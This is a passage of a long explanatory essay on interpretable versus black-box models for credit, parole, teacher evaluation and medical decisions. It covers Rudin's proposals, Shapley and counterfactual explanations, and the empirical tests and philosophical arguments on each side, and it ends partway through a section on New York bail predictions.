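Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model exists that performs as well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Her weaker proposal would require any organization introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

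Rudin's main rule is narrower than the title of her essay suggests. It permits an opaque model that is more accurate than every interpretable one, so in principle following it doesn't reduce accuracy. The CFPB's position on credit refusals, by contrast, depended on whether the lender's reasons were accurate. A lender that used an opaque model and always explained its decisions accurately would satisfy the CFPB, but it would still break Rudin's rule if an interpretable model performed as well.

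Rudin expects the organization with the black box to look for an interpretable model, but it has little reason to look hard. A regulator would also have to decide how small a difference in performance to ignore, since two models rarely get identical scores. Her reporting rule also relies on the company's effort, because a company can publish poor results for an interpretable model it barely tried to improve. She expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, which seems plausible only if outsiders can obtain the data and build a better one.

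Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, go further and argue that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions for models that are 100 percent accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, and for cases where building an interpretable model is impractical. Outside Rudin's group, Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse the idea for medicine, although they concede that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data.

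### How to build a model people can read

The invented lender's scorecard was a simple additive model, in which each factor contributes to the score separately and the contributions add up. More flexible versions replace each factor's points with a curve. The general formula, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used in 2015, is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

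Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default. The function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds for yes-or-no outcomes. The constant β₀ is the starting point for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one factor raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the extra effect of two factors in combination.

Suppose the constant is −1, an applicant's credit use adds 0.8, and her length of history subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.5, or a default probability of about 38 percent. If the lender corrects her card balance and credit use then subtracts 0.2, the total falls to −1.5 and the probability to about 18 percent. No other contribution changes, so she can see exactly how much the error raised her predicted risk.

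The curves matter because many risks do not rise or fall steadily. A linear model has to add the same amount for every year of age, while a curve can show the risk of re-arrest falling through early adulthood and then leveling off, which Rudin considers more realistic. Combinations of two factors are harder to read than single curves, but a designer can draw each one as a colored grid. Caruana and colleagues add only the most useful pairs, and their pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible among its 46 factors.

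A decision tree instead asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf. A sparse tree has few leaves. To find one, an algorithm looks for the tree with the smallest value of:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each added leaf. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, chose one question at a time and could miss the best overall tree. Newer methods search for the best whole tree, using mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidates without testing them. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop CART, rated decision trees as good but not great predictors. Rudin argues that Breiman was wrong to judge all trees by CART.

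Point scores restrict an additive model further by using only small whole numbers, which a person can add without a computer. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to give poor results, so the RiskSLIM algorithm, from Rudin's group, instead chooses a whole number between −10 and 10 for each factor, minimizing prediction error plus a penalty of λ for every nonzero score. One RiskSLIM score for re-arrest within three years has five items. For example, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means an estimated risk of 26.9 percent, and a total of 2 means 73.1 percent.

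These searches can be computationally hard, and someone who knows the field must decide what would make the model readable. Rudin accepts that this takes more effort than training a black box and that many organizations lack the staff for it. She argues that in high-stakes settings, the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models starts from an observation by Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, within a chosen class, that satisfies:

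L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the designer will tolerate. If the best model gets 28 percent of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 29 percent wrong.

A simple model is likely to belong to this set if the set is large. Suppose every complex model has a simple neighbor that gives nearly the same outputs. A small set may contain the complex model but just miss its neighbor, while a set large enough to contain the complex model and everything near it must include the simple one. A still larger set can contain several such neighborhoods that don't overlap, each with its own simple model.

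Noise in outcomes helps make the set of models that perform about as well as the best one large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how analysts respond to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complex models fit the randomness in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts therefore limit themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about as well as the best one.

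None of this guarantees that a particular task has a simple, accurate model. The argument fails if some complex models have no simple model close to them, and even a large set may contain no model that a given applicant would find readable. The set can be tiny if a complicated formula determines the outcome with no randomness. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that anyone trying to explain an existing black box faces this problem, because its outputs follow such a formula. A simple copy will therefore probably be inaccurate. A simple model trained on what borrowers actually did may not have this problem.

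Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that a lender deciding whether to search for an interpretable model first run several standard algorithms. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the set of accurate models is probably large and the search is probably worthwhile.

But having many good models can make decisions harder to contest. On the credit data described below, boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) relied most on an outside agency's risk estimate. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, relied most on the share of credit in use, and an additive model relied most on recent credit inquiries. The three predicted about equally well, so lenders using them could refuse the same applicant for different reasons, all of them true. Reading one model would not tell her whether an equally good one would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues think this kind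 of evidence, among others, should count in a challenge. Algorithms that list every good sparse tree could help a reviewer find it.

### Arrests, loans and pneumonia

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists from the same algorithm, CORELS, averaged 66.5 percent accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida, while COMPAS averaged 66.0 percent on the same people. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the two were effectively equal.

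This is good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model. It is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and both had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people, so the readable list was no fairer by that measure.

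A defendant could at least object to the list. An 18-year-old man with no record would see that the prediction was based only on his age and sex, and his lawyer could argue that a court should not use them. Eric Loomis tried to make a similar argument against COMPAS in Wisconsin. According to Washington Monthly, he claimed that the tool had counted his being male against him, but the company would not reveal how the tool weighted sex.

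The credit example comes from a challenge that FICO, the major US credit-scoring company, ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 features for each. They had to build a black box that predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and then explain it. Rudin's team decided not to build a black box. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), they reasoned that most algorithms would perform almost equally well because each feature was already meaningful.

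*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a model that won a FICO award. The model sorts 23 features into 10 groups, such as length of credit history, calculates a small additive score for each group, and combines the 10 scores. The table gives its AUC and results from the pneumonia study described below.

| Model | Credit default | Death from pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
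| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.757 | 0.846 |
| Boosting | 0.789 | 0.849 |
| Best additive model | 0.806 | 0.858 |

An eight-layer neural network scored 0.792 on the credit data. Apart from the random forest, the models' scores differed by less than the variation between test samples, about 0.025, so the additive model performed about as well as the others, but not clearly better. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues also found a tree with seven leaves that was about 72 percent accurate, the same as the boosted trees. But all these borrowers were already considered likely to default, and results might differ for a lender's full pool of applicants. Rudin has also warned that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones, and her own group ran this comparison.

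The pneumonia case began in the mid-1990s with a project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate rule-based system, which people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and they died less often as a result. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

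The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression and accepted the loss of accuracy. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Their additive model learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the term and delete it. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause.

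Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed these errors, since the pattern improves the score on such a test. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but not a doctor deciding on treatment. The case strongly supports letting experts read a model before anyone uses it. It is less relevant to challenges by the people affected, because an asthmatic sent home as low risk would have had little reason to object.

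### Glenn Rodríguez and the Houston teachers

Glenn Rodríguez objected when New York's parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had been in prison since his teens for his part in a robbery in which an employee died, and he had not broken a prison rule in ten years. Washington Monthly reports that he traced the score to question 19, where the evaluator had ticked yes when asked whether he appeared "to have notable disciplinary issues".

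Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but the company kept the weights secret, so he could not show that it mattered. He got around this by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One had a similar record apart from question 19. When an evaluator changed another man's answer from yes to no, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Secrecy was the obstacle, since anyone who knew the weights could have calculated the answer's effect in minutes.

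A prison official agreed in writing that the wrong answer on Rodríguez's assessment should change, but nobody redid the assessment, even after he filed a formal grievance. He went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the same high score and won parole anyway. A readable model would have spared him the investigation, but he would still have needed someone to rerun the score. New York's board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticized the tool's lack of transparency in a *Times Union* op-ed noted by Fordham Law News (2023).

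Houston's school district rated teachers with a system called EVAAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS, which made the system, treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district never checked the scores, and the teachers' union sued.

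On May 4, 2017, a federal judge let the central claim brought by Houston's public school teachers go forward. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), public school teachers facing dismissal have a constitutional right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error. Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not run their own tests.

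Secrecy and complexity both made it hard for the teachers to check their scores. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on the others, so correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone's results. Even with the full formula, a teacher would have needed the data behind all her colleagues' scores to check her own.

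The judge did not require SAS to reveal its secrets or the district to use a simpler model. He wrote that the proper remedy for a policy incompatible with due process was to overturn it. He dismissed the union's other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The ruling therefore protects a teacher's ability to check the calculation, but not her interest in a good formula. It also rests on limits on government power, so it would not help someone denied a loan by a private lender.

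The case never went to trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported a settlement that October. According to the union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The local union's president said the agreement ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

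### Models with hundreds of terms

Even if each term in a model is readable, the whole model can be too long for the person affected by its decision to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues built another additive model, for hospital readmissions, from data with thousands of attributes. They recommend showing all the terms if there are fewer than 100, perhaps in order of importance, but they were writing for hospital staff with time to study the terms.

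Rudin argues that even a large interpretable model can give short reasons. She imagines a lender with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, one of which is a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts that have been overdue. An applicant who meets that ground needs to see only that one, because it is enough for refusal whatever else is in her file. The reason is complete and exact, unlike a post-hoc explanation of a black box. But if an applicant meets two grounds, disproving one will not change the decision, so the lender would have to show her both.

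Decisions made by additive models can be harder to explain and contest. Suppose an applicant misses the pass mark by 45 points because she lost half a point on each of 90 factors. Every contribution is visible, but no short list would explain the refusal, and correcting any one entry would barely change her score. The objection holds for models like this. A lender could avoid the problem by limiting the number of factors, but a rule that only required an interpretable model would not oblige it to.

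Designers may also be tempted to simplify their explanations. Rudin's team added short summaries to its credit model, such as a statement that the model had predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts averaged less than 48 months old. The team calls them summaries because they describe a pattern in the model's predictions, not how it calculates them. An applicant could easily mistake one for the reason she was refused.

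### Gaming a readable model

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people who know the factors will manipulate them. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed. If the factors in a credit score measure creditworthiness, an applicant who improves her score becomes a better risk, which the lender should welcome.

That works for paying down debt, but many factors that help predict an outcome do not cause it. Rudin makes this point about models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. An applicant who learns that having few accounts counts against her might open several more without becoming more likely to repay. The lender would then have to drop a factor that had predicted well, so publication could reduce accuracy somewhat, even if the original model was as good as any black box. The risk in credit is smaller than it sounds, because lenders already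 have to tell refused applicants their principal reasons, and FICO publishes the five categories behind its scores and the weight of each.

Designers can prevent gaming by using only facts that people can't change, but then genuine efforts to improve don't count either. ProPublica describes Louisiana's parole tool, TIGER, as built on such facts and taking no account of prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves. Before his hearing, one man had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, but none of this could improve his score. A prisoner who knows the factors in a tool like this can still challenge errors in his record, but if the record is correct, he can't change his score.

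## The case for keeping the opaque model and extracting its reasons

Rudin would let a lender keep an opaque model only if no interpretable one performs as well. Many lenders and software companies would keep it anyway and use a separate program to work out which factors counted most against each refused applicant.

The case for opaque models starts with accuracy. If a crude scorecard refuses someone who would have repaid, and every fact in her file is right, she has nothing to correct. A better model might have approved her. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a study by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology and data for lending, compared logistic regression and machine learning models. Some used only credit bureau records, and others added cash-flow data from bank accounts. FinRegLab reported that the machine learning model with both kinds of data predicted best in every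 subgroup and had the highest approval rates at most risk thresholds. The machine learning model with bureau data alone generally came second, so the extra data does not explain the whole gain. But logistic regression is easier to beat than the best additive models, which Rudin would use.

Supporters also argue that a lender can explain a single refusal by rerunning the opaque model, without the simplified copies that Rudin objects to. If the applicant proves that a balance is wrong, the lender can correct it and rescore her as easily as it could with a scorecard.

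Most of the people making this case work in the industry. Six researchers in the model risk group at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, wrote *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. People from the lender Discover and the software companies H2O.ai and SolasAI helped write *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, which calls machine learning a viable challenger to traditional credit models. Experian's *Fair Lending and Machine Learning Models* presents explainability as the response to the black-box problem. Lenders profit from approving more people who repay and fewer who default, and vendors need lenders to believe that the explanations work. Zest AI, which sells underwriting models, acknowledges in *Fair Lending & Compliance* that questions about explainability and fairness have made lenders hesitate to adopt such models widely.

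The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center that also promotes industry adoption, takes a more qualified position. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) recommend interpretable models whenever performance requirements allow, which leaves room for an opaque model when they don't. But the group warns that explanations added afterward can create misplaced confidence in such a model.

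### Dividing a score among its factors

The usual way to extract reasons comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how members of a team should divide their joint earnings if each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. He imagined the members joining in every possible order and gave each member the average change in the total when that member joined. In credit scoring, the factors are the members, and the total to be divided is the gap between two applicants' scores.

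The Wells Fargo researchers compare a refused applicant with an approved one. They start with the approved applicant's record, replace its values with the refused applicant's one factor at a time, and run the model after each replacement. The Shapley value of factor k is its average effect over all the orders in which they could make the replacements:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

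K is the number of factors. S is a set of factors replaced before k, and |S| is how many it contains. v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the approved applicant's. The sum runs over every possible S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before k. Three factors have six orders. Factor k comes first in two and last in two, so the empty set and the set of both other factors each have a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the remaining two, once after each of the other factors, so each set containing just one of them has a weight of 1/6.

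The values always add up to the difference between the two scores. Shapley proved that only his method of division meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never changes the total gets nothing.

Computing the exact values this way takes eight runs of the model for three factors and about a million for 20, since each added factor doubles the number of runs. Models with hundreds of inputs therefore need approximations or shortcuts. If the factors interact only in pairs, the Wells Fargo method needs four runs per pair. The most popular software, SHAP, compares the applicant with an average over many people instead of with one approved applicant.

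The lender writes the notice by taking the most negative values first and translating each into a reason code, a standard phrase for notices. Suppose an applicant scored 40 points below the comparison applicant, and the values are −25 for card use, −20 for length of history, −5 for recent applications and +10 for payment history. The lender would list card use, length of history and recent applications. Payment history raised her score, so it can't be a reason for refusing her. If the model predicts the probability of default instead of a score, harmful factors have positive values and the lender picks the largest.

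### Forty points that depend on two factors

Shapley values can be hard to interpret when factors interact. Suppose an opaque model with a pass mark of 200 deducts 40 points only from people who have both a short credit history and high card use. The comparison applicant has neither and scores 205, while the refused applicant has both and scores 165.

If the program changes length of history first, the score stays at 205, and changing card use then takes off all 40 points. In the other order, card use has no effect and length of history takes off the 40 points. Each factor's effect is 0 in one order and −40 in the other, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −20.

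An applicant who saw those numbers would reasonably think that correcting her card balance would raise her score only to 185, which is still a refusal. In fact, correcting either her card balance or the length of her history would restore all 40 points and get her approved.

Two other models would give her exactly the same Shapley values:

| How the model deducts points | Shapley value of each factor | Score after correcting only card use |
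|---|---|---|
| 20 points for each factor | −20 | 185, refused |
| 40 points if she has both | −20 | 205, approved |
| 40 points if she has either or both | −20 | 165, refused |

The values are correct in every row, because they are averages and the averages are the same. But the applicant can't learn from them whether proving one error would be enough. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a similar result about evidence of default. If a credit file contains two copies of the same delinquency, the second copy a lender sees adds nothing. Two other facts may be informative only together. In both cases, averaging over the orders in which the lender could see them gives each item half of the evidence.

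A US refusal notice doesn't have to include the numbers, so the method works well for that purpose here. Both factors contributed to the refusal and would appear in the notice, and either could help her find the mistake. But a problem arises if she, or an employee handling her complaint, treats −20 as the number of points a correction would restore.

### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

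A counterfactual explanation gives her that missing information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Each states the smallest change in a person's facts that would have led to a different result. A program looks for the record x′ that is closest to her actual record x and that the model would approve:

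minimize d(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ pass mark

Here d measures the distance between the two records. With the model that deducts 40 points only for the combination, the lender could tell her that she would have passed if either her card use had been low or her history had been long, with the other unchanged. If she knows that the balance on file is wrong, she could conclude that this mistake alone caused the refusal. With either of the other models, no single change would be enough, and she would learn that she had to correct both facts.

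The lender can check a counterfactual by entering the changed record and running the model. This makes it easier to verify than a claim that card use was the most important factor, which depends on the applicant chosen for comparison. But finding the smallest change requires a common scale for things as different as years of history and dollars of debt. On one scale, the program might report only the change in length of history, and an applicant whose card balance was wrong would not learn that correcting it could have changed the result. A notice that listed every fact whose correction alone could have changed the result would be better for someone looking for mistakes.

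The program must also avoid impossible records. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so lowering the balance alone produces a record that nobody could have. Shapley calculations that mix two people's records can also produce impossible combinations. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat balance, limit and card use as one block and change them together.

The Wells Fargo researchers suggest that a lender could combine the two methods by using the nearest record that would pass as the comparison applicant when it computes Shapley values. They see this as the most favorable choice for the person refused, but warn that the line between approval and refusal is an estimate. A comparison that differs for every applicant may also be hard to explain to customers. Their alternative is to search only among changes that the applicant can easily make. This makes sense for recourse, but it could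 hide an error in a fact she can't change, such as the date she opened her first account.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

The main test of these tools on credit models is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a joint study by FinRegLab and two professors then at Stanford's business school. It examined tools from vendors including Zest AI, H2O.ai and SolasAI, along with open-source tools that the research team set up itself. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported the project. The study does not identify which vendor got which result, so a lender can't use it to choose a vendor.

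The team used credit bureau records for more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predicted serious card delinquency, bankruptcy or a charged-off card debt within two years of opening an account. The boosted trees (AUC 0.871) and larger neural network (AUC 0.860) used 652 inputs, while the logistic regression (AUC 0.820) used 44. The team tuned the simpler models by trial and error and the complex ones by a systematic search, and it did not set out to find the best interpretable model. The 0.05 gap in AUC is therefore a poor estimate of how much predictive performance is lost by requiring an interpretable model.

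The researchers counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent as refused and sampled 3,000 such applicants. Each tool had to name the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal. Five vendors took part in this task, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Most tools used SHAP. The others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs for records similar to the applicant's.

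Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. First they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these people too. Then they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether her predicted risk fell below 10 percent. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random. The table shows the averages for the complex models and logistic regression.

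| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar people approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Similar people approved, logistic | Approved after changes, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools did far better than picking inputs at random, while LIME did only slightly better. Those SHAP tools also beat a harder comparison, in which the researchers changed the inputs most closely correlated with the ones the tools had named. This is the best evidence for the vendors' position, because it shows that some tools can find inputs closely tied to a refusal even among hundreds.

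Some tools ranked SHAP values by size and ignored whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant. In the earlier example, such a tool would list the applicant's good payment history ahead of her recent applications. On the complex models, these tools did clearly worse than SHAP tools that took the direction of each factor into account. A lender that bought "SHAP explanations" without asking how the factors were ranked could get either kind.

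The results in the table are not error rates for refusal notices. If the model approved someone similar, the tool may have named the wrong four inputs, or that person may have had strengths elsewhere that made up for them. Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that they could compare the tools with one another and with the benchmarks but could not confirm that the named inputs were the most important. The credit bureau also made them hide the names of some inputs from the vendors, so nobody tested the last step, in which a lender translates inputs into reason codes. That step can lose a lot of information when a model has hundreds of inputs and a notice has room for about four reasons.

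Good tools often disagreed. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two tools that ranked harmful SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 for logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess report that most of the disagreement on complex models disappears once they allow for related inputs, such as payments 30 and 60 days late, but their figures only partly support this. Grouping the inputs into 14 kinds, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the average from 1.8 to 2.3. It reached 3.1 only when they grouped the inputs into four products, such as mortgages and credit cards, and "credit card" would be a useless reason for a refusal. The inputs on which the tools differed did tend to be more closely correlated than randomly chosen pairs.

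The vendors also had to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. This tests recourse, but it also shows how many facts may have to change before an applicant can get a loan. For logistic regression, the tools proposed an average of eight changes, which would have been enough for 80 percent of applicants. For boosted trees, they proposed an average of 62, which would have been enough for 36 percent. The most successful tool would have gotten 98 percent approved, with an average of 235 changes each. Many of the applicants were far above the 10 percent limit, so the results would probably be better for people who narrowly missed it.

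For about 35 percent of applicants, none of the inputs that a tool named as reasons were among those it proposed changing, so an applicant may need both kinds of explanation. The low success rates also suggest that correcting one input to a complex model will often not reverse a refusal, unless the error affects many related inputs, as a wrongly recorded default might.

FinRegLab's 2025 study built on this work but compared models and data sources. It strengthens the case that machine learning can widen access to credit, but the 2023 results remain the main evidence on whether lenders can explain such models.

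### Turning explanations back into predictions

Selbæk and Hammer, two researchers in Oslo, tried a more direct test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They reasoned that if an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They had no outside funding and declared no competing interests.

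The researchers computed SHAP values for a sample of cases and, for each input, plotted the average SHAP value at each level of that input. To predict a new case, they read one number from each curve and added them up. They fitted only a constant, so a good prediction had to come from the explanation. On cases outside that sample, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the opaque models' outputs, compared with 54 percent for LIME. When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the predictions became worse than guessing the average.

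Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well the curves predicted actual outcomes. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917. An interpretable additive model trained directly on the outcomes, with one curve per input, had 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations had 0.895. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations is preferable, because the user keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model would.

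The same numbers also support Rudin. Adding up the SHAP curves gives an additive model that is slightly less accurate than the one the researchers trained directly. The researchers attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage of 0.017 over that additive model to interactions between inputs, which no explanation of this kind can convey. The curves therefore leave out the part of the opaque model that justified keeping it. They are least informative for people whose results depend on such interactions, like the applicant who lost 40 points for a combination.

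The study used 13 public datasets, on subjects including wine quality, spam email, heart disease and the strength of concrete. Eight had yes-or-no outcomes, for which AUC makes sense. None concerned credit, and the researchers excluded a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, which makes it hard to tell good curves from bad ones. Lending data may contain more or fewer important interactions than these datasets, so the gap may be a different size in lending.

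The averages also can't show whether one applicant's reasons are right. Her own SHAP values include the effects of interactions and add up exactly to the difference between her score and the average. Selbæk and Hammer averaged such values across people with similar levels of each input and measured how well the resulting curves predicted across many cases, but they did not test the individual values. In the 40-point example, the curve for high card use would combine people with short histories, who lose points for it, with people with long histories, who lose none, so it could predict well for the group and still be wrong about her.

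## The case for judging models by their results instead of their reasons

Some critics of interpretability requirements think that explanations matter much less than accuracy. They want regulators to ask how often a model is wrong, who is harmed by its mistakes, and whether the alternatives do better. A lender that gives up a more accurate model for a readable one will refuse more people who would have repaid, or approve more who will default. Most of the people this harms will never use an explanation to contest a decision.

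### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors justify some treatments by the fact that patients get better, even when they don't know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century although why it works remains uncertain.

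London also points out that plausible explanations have supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

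Doctors' judgments are often opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in the trials, a doctor may rely on associations she can't fully explain. A computer model has the advantage that researchers can readily measure and improve its accuracy. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets the harm to patients.

London reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. In his view, the model correctly predicted that patients with asthma rarely died under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He would allow a model only for the specific task on which tests have shown that it works, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule would have prevented the model from being used to send asthmatics home. But applying the rule required someone to notice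 that predicting deaths and allocating care were different tasks, and the researchers noticed because they could read one of the models. A trial might also have exposed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had been sent home. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* accordingly treats opacity as a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that doctors use it well.

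Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, turn London's charge of lethal prejudice against him. An accurate model helps patients only if doctors interpret its output correctly and patients accept it, so a less accurate model that doctors understand may do more good. There is some evidence that doctors follow a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a tool for classifying liver cancers that made pathologists more accurate when its prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Still, Hatherley and his co-authors are disputing which model produces better results, and a trial comparing the two could settle that.

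*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Many loan refusals are closer to autonomous decisions, since the lender may send the notice before any professional has looked at the application.

### Interpretability as a means to other ends

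Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as knowing that a decision was justified or did not discriminate. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they overlook other ways to find this out.

A regulator could read every line of a credit scorecard and still not realize how much its factors disadvantage one ethnic group. Comparing approvals and defaults across groups would reveal this discrimination even if no one could read the model. The three-rule list for predicting arrests is easy to read, but researchers found its higher false positive rate for Black defendants by counting errors.

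Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of her paper, quotes a comparison to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons had fired. This is a good objection to tracing signals through a neural network, but a weaker one to a scorecard, because a credit card balance is both an input to the calculation and something people cite when they argue about whether somebody can afford a loan. Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

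Contestability is harder than fairness to secure without legible grounds, but it may be possible. A lender with an opaque model could show a refused applicant everything in her file and rerun the model whenever she proved an entry wrong. If the file had 20 entries, she might not need any reasons for the refusal, but with several hundred she would need help deciding which ones to check.

### Bail decisions in New York

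The best-known evidence that better prediction could spare people harm comes from New York City, where judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, they used more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and the same case information that judges had, but not race or ethnicity.

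Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose some of them to jail, and compare the result with that of stricter judges who had jailed the same share. Everyone the model chose had been free, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court.

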